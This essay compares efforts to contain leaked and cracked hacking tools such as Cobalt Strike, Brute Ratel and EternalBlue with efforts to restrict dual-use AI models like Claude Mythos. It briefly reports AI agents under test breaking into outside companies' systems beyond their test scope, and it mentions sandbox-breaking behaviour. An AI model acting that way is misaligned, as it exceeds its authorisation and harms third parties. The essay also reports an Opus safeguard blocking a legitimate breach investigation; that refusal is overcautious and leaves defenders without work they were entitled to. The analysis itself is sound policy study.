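# What leaked and cracked offensive security tools teach about containing dual-use AI

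## Offensive security tools, restricted AI models and the task of containing them

An offensive security tool is software that breaks into computers or controls them, built for authorised testing or for government operations. Such tools are dual-use, because an extortionist can break into a hospital's network with the same program the hospital uses to find its weaknesses. For two decades, copies of these tools have leaked from the people who made or bought them. Since April 2026, some AI developers have faced a similar problem, because their models can now find and exploit software flaws so well that the developers restrict who can use that ability. There is a long record of what happens when owners try to keep control of the older tools, but AI developers have only a few months of experience with their models.

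### A penetration test, step by step

The main lawful use of these tools outside government operations is the penetration test, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A vulnerability scan only lists weaknesses, but a penetration tester usually goes on to exploit one, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out. The tester's software must therefore be able to carry out a real attack. The client's permission makes the attack lawful, but the software works equally well without it.

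CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has described one such exercise in detail. In early 2023 its testers attacked a large federal agency without warning the people who defended the network. They began with a flaw. The agency ran a web server with an Oracle program for which a fix already existed, and for three months nobody there had installed it. (Had Oracle not yet issued a fix, the flaw would have been a zero-day, which is worth more to an attacker because the defender has nothing to install.)

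The testers then used an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to run their own programs on a server behind the web server. This let them upload an implant, a program an attacker leaves on a victim's computer to control it. The implant connected to a command-and-control server, the machine from which the operators send orders. The traffic went out through the ports used for ordinary web browsing, which the agency had left open.

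After that, the team mostly hunted for passwords. It got a weak one from an old backup file that anyone on the server could read, and used it to move through much of that part of the network. It got into the Windows part separately, through a phishing message that one employee opened. There it found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open share. Two of the most important accounts had passwords more than eight years old, and the team used them to take control of the whole Windows network. The defenders noticed none of this, even when a bug in one implant produced 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon.

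CISA judged that the problem was partly that the agency looked for things it already knew to be bad. Much security software does the same, relying on detection signatures, which are published patterns that identify a tool's files or traffic. The testers avoided reusing file names or files that a signature could match.

The testers promptly told their contacts at the agency that the fix for the Oracle flaw was missing, but the agency took more than two weeks to install it. In about the same time, somebody published exploit code for the flaw in a popular open-source attack framework. An unknown third party also exploited the flaw, though CISA does not say whether it used the published code.

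### How owners hold their tools

Some owners of offensive tools sell them. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for the later steps of an intrusion, when the attacker is already inside and wants to stay and spread. Its implant is called Beacon. According to MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, Cobalt Strike can carry its commands inside ordinary web traffic or the look-ups that turn site names into addresses. The catalogue classifies it as malware and links it to the SolarWinds compromise, an espionage campaign that the US and British governments attribute to Russia.

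According to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*, the company sells one-year licences from $3,540 per user, but only after checking who the customer is and what they want the tool for. Fortra says the US government also requires this vetting. Many criminals instead run a cracked copy, altered to work without a valid licence.

Governments mostly keep their exploits secret, and they need to, because a zero-day is useful only until the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. Disclosure lets other attackers use the exploit and also prompts the maker to start on a fix. This happened to the US National Security Agency when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the agency.

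Other tools are free for anyone to download, including Metasploit, an open-source framework that delivers ready-made exploits. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but Happe and colleagues argue that it was still limited by its curated set of modules and its need for a human operator to pick the target.

In practice, these tools overlap. MITRE notes that Cobalt Strike uses other well-known tools, including Metasploit and Mimikatz. A seller who turns a customer away therefore withholds only part of what the product can do, because the customer can get those other tools elsewhere.

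### What a restricted AI model is

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of a model with fewer safeguards, that its developer offers only to approved users. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and the filters that block them.

The present arrangements began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Goldstein recounts the company's reasons in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. The model had found thousands of zero-days, 99 per cent of them still unpatched when the model was announced. Anthropic's engineers, some with no formal security training, could ask it in the evening for a way into a system and have a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic gave access to a consortium of several dozen organisations, including Apple, Google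 and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

About nine weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the public launch of Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. The current pair, from November 2026, works in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are one underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply and pass vetting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reads the safety documentation as showing that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

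*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that filters on Fable block penetration testing and exploit writing, and that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place. Anthropic is therefore restricting a setting on a model that can hack. Every Fable customer already sends requests to that model, so a filter has to detect the harmful ones.

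Business customers who have not been vetted for Mythos have an intermediate level of access. They can use the model inside Claude Security, a product designed to get flaws in code fixed by scanning for them and tracking the repairs.

The filter needs tuning, and the tuning is hard to judge from outside. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. That may well be right if most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they were.

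Test scores show why a developer would go to this trouble. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of the test's 1,829 already published flaws, or about 1,640, against 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Finding a published flaw is not quite the same as finding a new one, but the gain between two successive versions is large. Opus 5.5, a different Anthropic model, scored 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off, so the ability is not confined to Mythos.

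Finding flaws is only the first step of an intrusion. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether models can carry out the rest on a simulated company network. A full attack there has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10. Both versions are older than the Mythos now available.

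### What it means to contain something

How well a hacking tool or AI model is contained depends on three things one can at least try to measure: who can use it, what harm they do with it, and how long it takes others to get an equivalent.

The number of users is the easiest to estimate. Implants have to reach a command-and-control server, and researchers can scan the internet for these servers and count them. The count is rough because one operator may run twenty servers, and honest testers run them too. The developer of a hosted model has better data in its list of accounts, although the list does not identify the person using each account.

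Harm is much harder to measure. Victims often do not notice an attack, as the federal agency in the 2023 exercise did not. Even a clear fall in attacks with one tool may mean only displacement, in which attackers switch to another tool when the first becomes harder to use. For AI models, much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers used models mainly to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information or debugging malicious code, and rarely for novel attacks. Those reports cover only the misuse that the companies caught. Happe and colleagues also describe a July 2026 case that they call the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model.

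The time before others catch up matters because defenders can use it to fix flaws that the next such model could otherwise find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had access to Mythos Preview and counted 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 the year before.

The interval can be shorter than expected. In April 2026, Goldstein cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, and expected rivals to catch up within months, as they usually do. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month, and Happe and colleagues rate its abilities as comparable.

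We keep these quantities separate because one can change while another stays the same. Even if Anthropic vetted every Mythos customer perfectly, that would not change what GPT-5.5 can do. A seller could halve the number of cracked copies in use without changing the number of victims.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The biggest practical difference between offensive security tools and restricted AI models is where they run. A hacking tool usually runs on the user's own machine. Its owner can hide a watermark, a unique identifier, in each copy to learn whose copy leaked, but can't get the copy back that way. A restricted model usually stays on its developer's servers, an arrangement known as hosted access. The developer sees the requests, can refuse them, and can close an account. It can also withdraw the model entirely, whereas a seller of downloadable software could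 not withdraw copies already in use. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It also had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time under US export controls, and access returned for a set of American organisations once the government approved.

Hosting protects a model only while nobody outside the developer has its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos could use it much as a criminal uses a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, though they would need much more hardware. Developers of open-weight models give up hosted control from the start by letting anyone download the weights, and Happe and colleagues note that users can remove the safeguards. They also cite recent research in which small models achieved competitive results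 at penetration testing. If those results hold up, the period before others have an equivalent will end with an open-weight release that nobody can recall.

The other large difference is purpose. An exploit takes advantage of one flaw, and Cobalt Strike simulates attackers. A model that can break into a network can also write software, answer letters and repair the flaws it finds, so its developer cannot simply restrict it to penetration testers. The developer has to sort requests by intent, but requests for attack and defence look alike. After one of OpenAI's agents (a model that acts on its own through other software) broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to help investigate. Opus's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so the staff turned to an open-weight model.

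A general capability also remains useful after individual flaws are fixed. Someone who writes an exploit can warn the software's maker and withhold the code until a fix is out, after which the exploit is of little use on patched machines. Happe and colleagues argue that such disclosure is practically infeasible for an AI agent, since there is no particular flaw to report. Oracle's fix stopped the exploit used to break into the federal agency's server, but there is no equivalent fix for a model that can look for new flaws.

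The agents can also escape containment without being stolen. A conventional tool does roughly what its operator configures it to do, but agents being tested at both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside companies' systems that were not part of the test. Licence checks and customer vetting don't prevent this, because the user in those cases was the developer.

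## Selling copies under licence, and pursuing the cracked ones

Cobalt Strike went on sale in 2012. Its first owner, the Washington company Strategic Cyber, foresaw that criminals would want it. According to Recorded Future's *Out of the Blue* (2019), the company vetted buyers and charged significant fees. This gave it some control over sales, but much less over who eventually obtained a copy.

Much of Cobalt Strike's value lay in convenience. Its developer had taught a course on attacking company networks in 2011, and according to the Cobalt Strike website, he designed the first release to do things his students had done by hand. Britain's National Crime Agency thinks the same convenience attracted criminals. Legal versions come with a range of tools, free guides and training videos, so someone with a pirated copy needs little skill or money to use it.

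### The licence check and the trial version

A licensed copy of Cobalt Strike needs an encrypted authorisation file containing details of the buyer's licence. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* describes the current check. The program's updater downloads the file from Fortra's server, and later checks run on the customer's own machine. The software reads the file when it starts and again at 10 a.m. every day. If the licence has expired, the software won't start, and a server that is already running shuts down after a 14-day grace period.

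Cobalt Strike contacts Fortra only for updates. This suits testers, who sometimes work on networks with no internet connection. It also means that Fortra cannot disable a copy remotely.

For years, anyone could also download a free trial. The developer explained on the Cobalt Strike blog that the trial of version 3.0 was the full product with "tells" added so that ordinary security software would catch it. One was a label in its web traffic containing the EICAR string, harmless text that antivirus products treat as malware so that customers can test them. From version 3.6, the trial also stopped encrypting the commands it sent and the data it brought back.

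This was a reasonable design for honest customers, who could try the product in a lab and had no reason to hide it. But the trial contained nearly everything an attacker needed. Recorded Future reports that criminals and state hackers downloaded trials and cracked them, and that unauthorised copies then appeared on dark-web markets. Some attackers seem to have left the encryption off. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run group that analyses attacks, examined a Beacon from a criminal spam campaign of July 2019 and found its encryption switched off, as in the trial, so anyone who had recorded the traffic could read it.

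Most of the Cobalt Strike deployments whose payloads PwC and BlackBerry could examine used a cracked or trial version, according to work cited by Recorded Future.

### From cracked copies to leaked source code

HelpSystems, now called Fortra, bought Cobalt Strike in March 2020. That month, the security firm Binary Defense warned that attackers could use version 4.0, then about three months old, without registering or paying.

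The next leak came in November 2020, when somebody posted what looked like the source code of Cobalt Strike 4.0 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Security Affairs' *The alleged decompiled source code of Cobalt Strike toolkit leaked online* reports that the person had decompiled the program, turning the finished software back into readable code, and had removed the licence check. People who have the source code can change the tool, not just run it as they could with a cracked copy. DomainTools' *A Pain in the RaaS* said that other users had copied the repository 172 times within days.

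Much of the growth in criminal use of Cobalt Strike came before this leak, although Thomas, in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*, treats the leak as the event that opened the tool to criminals in general. The leak must have helped. But the security firm Proofpoint counted 161 per cent more attacks with Cobalt Strike in 2020 than in 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude*, though it would not disclose the underlying numbers. Since the source code appeared only in November, most of the attacks in 2020 must have used copies already in circulation.

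Recorded Future (2021) cites a Cisco Talos finding that 66 per cent of ransomware attacks in the last quarter of 2020 involved Cobalt Strike. Talos could count only the attacks it knew about. Even so, ransomware groups were routinely using a licensed product whose customers were vetted.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

In 2021 criminals used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system. According to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*, an employee fell for a phishing email with a malicious spreadsheet, and the intruders used that person's computer to get into the network, where they moved from hospital to hospital for weeks.

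On 31 March 2021, antivirus software at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) detected Cobalt Strike and the password-stealing tool Mimikatz on the first infected workstation, according to BornCity's *Insides on Ireland's health service executive ransomware case in May 2021*, which draws on the independent review that the HSE commissioned. The Stack, a technology news site, reports from the same review that the software raised many alerts about Cobalt Strike and that nobody escalated them. The HSE had no monitoring team able to investigate such alerts across its network.

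On 14 May the intruders set off a ransomware program called Conti. By then they had hijacked more than 80 per cent of the HSE's IT system, and an organisation of over 100,000 people went offline. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and payroll, according to the HIPAA Journal. The HSE and the Irish government said on the day of the attack they would not pay a ransom. Recovery took more than four months. HHS, the US health department, calls the attack the largest known on a health service's computers.

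Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70. The short detection time is less impressive than it looks, because the HSE detected the attack only when the ransomware itself alerted it.

It is hard to say how much of this damage to blame on the cracked copy. Without Cobalt Strike, the intruders would still have had Mimikatz and other free tools. The antivirus program recognised the copy six weeks before the ransomware ran, and a response then might have stopped the attack. Still, the intruders chose Cobalt Strike, and its licensing did not stop them from using it.

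Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries to ransomware families "associated with or deployed by" cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Some of those attacks may therefore not have involved Cobalt Strike itself.

### Brute Ratel, the rival that was supposed to be harder to steal

Brute Ratel, a competitor to Cobalt Strike, went on sale in December 2020. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, sold it partly on its ability to avoid detection. Gallagher reports in *The Phantom Menace* that Nayak claimed no antivirus software had detected Brute Ratel's implant and insisted that criminals could not pirate or abuse the product as they had Cobalt Strike.

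Criminals were using Brute Ratel before anyone cracked it. In July 2022 investigators from the security company Sophos found it in a ransomware case, and some attackers reportedly set up sham American firms to buy licences. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, could at least revoke a licence when he learned of misuse.

He lost that option in September. On the 13th, somebody uploaded an archive to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products and shares them with researchers. BushidoToken (2022), in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*, identifies it as a valid copy of version 1.2.2, which still needed an activation key. Somebody then removed the key check, and the cracked version circulated in private Telegram groups. By the end of the month it was on the main Russian- and English-language crime forums.

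Accounts conflict over who leaked the archive. On 28 September Nayak accused MDSec, a security company that sells its own attack tool, of leaking and uploading it. BushidoToken calls the accusation unfounded and disproven, and says nobody knows who the uploader was. Gallagher reports that the upload came from a user in Ukraine, but that doesn't establish how the user got the file. Nayak also said that a Russian-speaking group called Molecules cracked it. Thomas repeats this, but the claim seems to rest on Nayak's word.

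MDSec conceded that hackers can crack any licensing system, and said it relied on several layers of control for its own product.

Cracked copies of Brute Ratel did not replace Cobalt Strike in the months after they appeared, although many people had expected them to. Gallagher searched Sophos's customer data from September 2022 to March 2023 and found fewer than 20 separate detections of Brute Ratel outside tests and simulations, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. The count may miss some Brute Ratel attacks, because Sophos often blocked an attack as generic malware before its software could identify the tool.

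Gallagher suggests several reasons, and two of them are relevant to containment. The upload gave security companies the same copy the criminals had, so the companies could quickly write detections for it. That probably hurt Brute Ratel more than it would have hurt Cobalt Strike, because Brute Ratel's main attraction was avoiding detection. Nayak's later changes may also have made new versions harder to crack. Underground sellers were asking $4,000 for a recent version, $1,000 above the official price, which suggests that buyers couldn't easily get it free.

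The tool remained in use, however. *From a Single Click* (RussianPanda9xx, Fotopoulos and Salem, 2025) describes an intrusion of nearly two months in which attackers used both Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike. The intrusion began with a malicious file first seen in May 2024.

### From copyright notices to a court order

An owner's simplest response to a cracked copy is to ask the website offering it to take it down. In September 2021 HelpSystems (2021) stated in a notice to GitHub under US copyright law that it owned Cobalt Strike, and asked GitHub to remove the program and its decompiled source code, including copies that other users had made. Five weeks later it sent a second notice covering more copies, as well as licence files that people were sharing online. By the spring of 2023 the company had taken hundreds of legal measures, including notices, according to Information Security Buzz.

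A notice of this kind can make a copy harder to find, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has already downloaded one and is running it on a rented server. To act against those servers, Fortra went to court alongside Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association through which health organisations share information about threats.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty was not knowing whom to sue. US courts allow claims against unnamed defendants, known as John Does, and SecurityWeek reports that this one listed 16. According to the complaint, they included members of the Conti, BlackCat and LockBit ransomware groups and people who sell access to hacked networks.

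Microsoft's announcement says the action "also includes copyright claims" over Microsoft's and Fortra's code, and names no other claims. Microsoft's earlier cases usually had a broader legal basis. For example, the *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia lists claims under the main US computer-crime statute, trademark law and the common-law wrong of interfering with someone's property. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that trademark claims have featured in nearly every such case that Microsoft, Google and Meta have brought since 2010.

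Copyright has a practical advantage over computer-crime law against cracked products, because the unauthorised copy is itself the violation, whoever is running it and whether or not they have attacked anyone yet. A plaintiff who relies on computer-crime law has to connect a server to an intrusion.

On 31 March 2023 the federal court for the Eastern District of New York granted the order. According to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023), it let the three organisations seize domain names used to store and share malicious versions of Cobalt Strike. They could also notify the companies hosting such versions at US internet addresses and have those addresses taken down. The order covered future addresses, so the plaintiffs did not need a new case each time the criminals moved to a new one. It also included a temporary restraining order against people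 infringing the copyright.

Taking over a command-and-control server's address cuts the attacker off from the infected machines that report to it. In Health-ISAC's *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals*, the association's security chief said this would essentially release those machines from the criminals' control. The implant, however, stays on each machine until someone removes it.

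A more recent case shows how quickly such a suit can move. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) lists the filings in a Florida suit against the operators of another set of malicious domains. Microsoft filed on 10 June 2026 and asked the court to keep the case secret, since defendants who hear of a suit early can move their servers. The next day the judge sealed the case and issued a temporary restraining order. Microsoft had no street address for the defendants, so it published its notice to them on a website on 24 June, and they had 21 days to respond. The court issued a preliminary injunction on 7 July.

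People running criminal servers have little reason to appear in court. If they stay away, the plaintiff can win by default, as Microsoft did in *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, a case about a network of more than nine million infected computers.

The order had no direct force abroad. Microsoft said it would notify hosting companies in Latin America and the European Union, but a foreign company could treat the notice as a request.

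### Operation Morpheus

Operation Morpheus, the police operation that followed in 2024, relied on similar requests, but these carried more authority. It grew out of an investigation that began in 2021. The National Crime Agency led it, and Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated it across borders. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) says that investigators and private companies exchanged almost 1.2 million technical clues to malicious activity, and that Europol held more than 40 coordination meetings.

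Once a scan has found Cobalt Strike servers, researchers have to separate the criminals' servers from those of honest testers. They can often identify cracked copies because those copies can't get official updates. For example, Cobalt Strike servers added a stray space to some of their web responses until the developer removed it in a January 2019 update. Servers that kept sending the space after that were more likely to be unlicensed. Researchers also compare the servers' addresses with records of known attacks.

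The police or a private partner then sends an abuse notification to the hosting company, telling it that one of its customers may be running malware. The hosting company decides what to do, unless the police have the legal power to take the server down themselves. Operation Morpheus used both notifications and police takedowns.

In the week of 24 to 28 June 2024, the investigators flagged 690 addresses at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 were down, or 86 per cent. That is a high rate of cooperation for so many companies in so many countries. It is a weaker measure of how much criminal use remained, because the 690 were only the addresses that investigators had found and chosen to flag. In its review of 2020, Recorded Future counted 393 Cobalt Strike servers that common detection methods missed, and believed there were more. The announcements also don't give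 a figure for how many of the operators were back online a month later.

At least one server was active long before and after the operation. *The Complete Guide to Hunting Cobalt Strike*, from a company that sells tools for finding such servers, describes an address that had confirmed Cobalt Strike activity and operated continuously from December 2023 to October 2025. The guide doesn't say whether the investigators had flagged the address or whether the copy was unlicensed.

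Fortra reported on the whole campaign in March 2025. By then the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains and redirected their traffic to machines the attackers did not control. The average time from detecting an unauthorised server to taking it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra also claimed an 80 per cent fall in the unauthorised copies it observed.

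The shorter time to takedown may be the most useful of these results for defenders. The intruders in the Irish case had about eight weeks, and losing a server after two weeks would at least have interrupted them. But time to takedown is measured only from when somebody detects the server, and an attacker who finishes within a few days loses very little.

### Why the old copies stay in use

None of these measures destroyed any attacker's copy. Closing a server stops one installation, but the operator can rent another server and install the same copy there. Microsoft expected this and described its action as "not one and done". Fortra now sends a hosting company repeated notices until it removes an unauthorised copy, then watches for the copy to reappear. It has automated part of this process.

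Fortra can't recall a cracked copy because the licence is enforced by a check inside the program. If Fortra refuses to renew a customer's authorisation file, the unmodified software will eventually stop working, but a copy with the check removed will keep running. Making the program report to Fortra every day would not solve this, since whoever removed the present check could remove that one too.

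An owner can make the next version harder to steal. From version 4.9, each authorisation file works only with the release it was made for, so one leaked file no longer unlocks later releases. Files for version 4.8 and earlier still work across versions. Gallagher found that code from version 4.7 had been circulating since autumn 2022 and that later versions were on sale underground.

An old copy does lose some value, because it gets no new features or bug fixes and security products are updated to detect it. Schneier's *Cobalt Strike Vulnerability Affects Botnet Servers* discusses a bug that let an outsider crash a Cobalt Strike server by flooding its memory with false replies. Only licensed users could get the fix, which left the pirated servers exposed for a time. Cracked copies have still remained useful for years, because many victims are no better at noticing them than the HSE was.

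### What would work on stolen model weights

If somebody stole the weights of a restricted AI model and posted them online, the developer could begin as HelpSystems did, by asking websites to remove the files. A large model's files take longer to copy than a hacking tool, so removing them quickly might prevent some of the harm. But the developer would have no more power than HelpSystems had over anyone who had finished downloading.

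The legal grounds for pursuing unauthorised copies of an AI model might be weaker. People wrote Cobalt Strike's code, and copyright plainly covers it. It is less clear that copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by an automated training process. A developer might have to rely on trade-secret or computer-crime law instead, and would then lose the simple argument that every unauthorised copy is itself a violation.

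Domain seizures would work against anyone selling a public service built on stolen weights, because customers need an address to connect to. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records a related case, in which a federal judge in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that, the company alleged, helped foreign criminals get round the safeguards on its AI services. The models in that case were still on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could also change its own defences. If the weights had been stolen, the developer could have the reseller's website taken down but could not shut off the model behind it.

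The main method of Operation Morpheus would mostly fail against an AI model, because it depends on implants having to reach a server over the internet, which a model doesn't need to do. A user can run the model on a private machine, ask it to find flaws in software and save the answers, without opening any service that a scan could detect. If the user then broke into a network and left an implant, investigators might find the command-and-control server and have it closed, but the user could keep working with the model.

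Rented hardware is a partial exception. A large model needs powerful chips, and a thief without any would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could close the account if it learned what the customer was running. To find out, the company would need a tip or would have to inspect its customers' files, because a scan of the public internet would not reveal it.

The Cobalt Strike trial was the full product with some restrictions added, and criminals removed the restrictions. Claude Fable is likewise Mythos with stricter safeguards. Its customers can't remove the filters, which run on Anthropic's servers, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without them and try to remove any safeguards trained into it. Anthropic therefore has to guard the weights of its public model as closely as those of its restricted one.

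## Keeping a tool secret, and what happens when it is stolen

Intelligence agencies have no customers to license their exploits to, so they protect them by keeping them secret. While an exploit stays secret, everyone who runs the vulnerable software is exposed without knowing it. If someone steals the exploit, the agency can't recall it, just as Fortra can't recall a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, but the maker of the vulnerable software can fix the flaw.

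### The Shadow Brokers

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers posted their first collection of hacking tools online. They said the tools came from the Equation Group, the name security researchers use for a team they suspect is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Anyone could open the first batch, which attacked firewalls, the devices that filter traffic entering a company's network. Within a week the news site The Intercept had matched the code to an unpublished NSA manual from Edward Snowden's files.

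The group kept about 40 per cent of the material encrypted and put it up for auction. According to Fortune (2016), the group planned to close the bidding at a time of its choosing and keep the losing bidders' money. It also promised to publish everything if bids totalled about half a billion dollars. Bids fell far short of that, and most observers took the auction for a publicity stunt. The security company mnemonic (2017) also says that the group could not get the price it wanted.

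So the group gave the tools away. On 8 April 2017 it published the password to one of the encrypted files, and on 14 April it released a set of exploits for Microsoft Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, attacked the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It let an attacker run code on another computer without a password or a click from its user. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could therefore use EternalBlue to spread.

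Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, wrote that nobody knew who the group was or how it had got the files. Neither is publicly known today. Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home about 50 terabytes of secret data, went to prison in 2019, but nobody has shown that the group's material came from him, and the group kept posting while he was in custody.

### The timeline in days

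Microsoft had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On the day of the release, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed nine of the leaked exploits, including EternalBlue, as already dealt with. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) found it odd that the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January, before the fix, and that Microsoft had credited nobody with finding the flaw, although it credited many people with finding others. The obvious explanation is that the NSA had warned Microsoft, and security experts quoted by Fortune (2017) said it did so at some point after learning of the theft.

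| Date | Event | Days from the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2016 | First Shadow Brokers release | 213 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues the fix | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes EternalBlue | 31 after |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 after |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 after |

The NSA knew by August 2016 at the latest that someone had some of its tools, so up to 213 days passed between a known theft and a fix. It may not have known which tools were missing until the January list. Even so, an owner in that position has little reason to wait, since an exploit is no longer worth keeping secret once it has been stolen.

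Within two weeks of the April release, attackers had infected more than 200,000 machines with the leaked tools. WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread, followed 28 days after the leak. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. It infected more than 300,000 computers in four days, and slowed when a British researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running. Hospitals in parts of England turned patients away. Britain's health department later put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million, and estimates of the worldwide losses run up to $4 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

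NotPetya did more damage. The attackers, whom the same two governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk alone reported losses of up to $300 million. These totals are rough, and not all of the damage can be attributed to EternalBlue, because NotPetya had other ways to spread.

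### Why the fix was not enough

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. The US Department of Homeland Security began what it called an "aggressive awareness campaign" soon after Microsoft issued the patch in March, according to Fortune. Britain's National Audit Office found that the digital agency of England's health service had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Hospitals often delay updates because an update can break the software that runs a scanner or a laboratory.

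Some machines had no fix to install. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and, according to Trend Micro, issued a patch for XP and some other retired systems only after WannaCry. The lack of a patch for these systems probably explains little of the outbreak, because the security company Kaspersky found that about 98 per cent of the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, for which the fix had been available since March.

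NotPetya also spread to patched computers on many networks by stealing passwords from the memory of each infected computer and using them to log in to others. A company that had patched nearly all of its computers could still lose most of them through one it had missed.

The patch was still the most useful control. If the NSA had said nothing, every supported Windows machine would have been open to EternalBlue on the day of the leak, and Microsoft would have had to write a fix while the worm was spreading. Nobody can say how many infections Microsoft prevented by releasing the patch 59 days before the worm, because nobody counts the machines a worm fails to infect.

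### Theft by insiders

The CIA lost its tools to one of its own programmers. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, documents from 2013 to 2016 about how the agency could break into phones, web browsers and smart televisions. The programmer, Joshua Schulte, had copied them in April 2016 from the unit that built the tools. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him in 2024 to 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes.

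An internal CIA review, made public in 2020, described poor security in that unit. Staff shared administrator passwords, nothing effective stopped them from copying data to removable drives, and users could reach old data indefinitely. The reviewers could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about eleven months after it happened. The reviewers wrote that if Schulte had quietly passed the files to a foreign government instead, the CIA might still not have known.

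Vault 7 did less immediate damage than the Shadow Brokers' release, mainly because WikiLeaks at first held back the working code. The descriptions alone helped defenders. Cisco, for example, searched the documents and found a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches.

Peter Williams stole exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Over three years he sold at least eight components and received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

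Prosecutors put the loss at $35 million, which is what the exploits were worth to L3Harris and does not include any harm to people whose phones or computers the broker's customers may have attacked. A private sale is also harder to respond to than a public leak, because software makers do not know they have anything urgent to fix. Better passwords would have made Schulte's theft harder, but Williams ran the business and had a legitimate reason to have access.

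### Capture and resale

An agency can also lose an exploit by using it. When the agency attacks a network, it sends its code through equipment it doesn't own, and a skilled defender may record that code.

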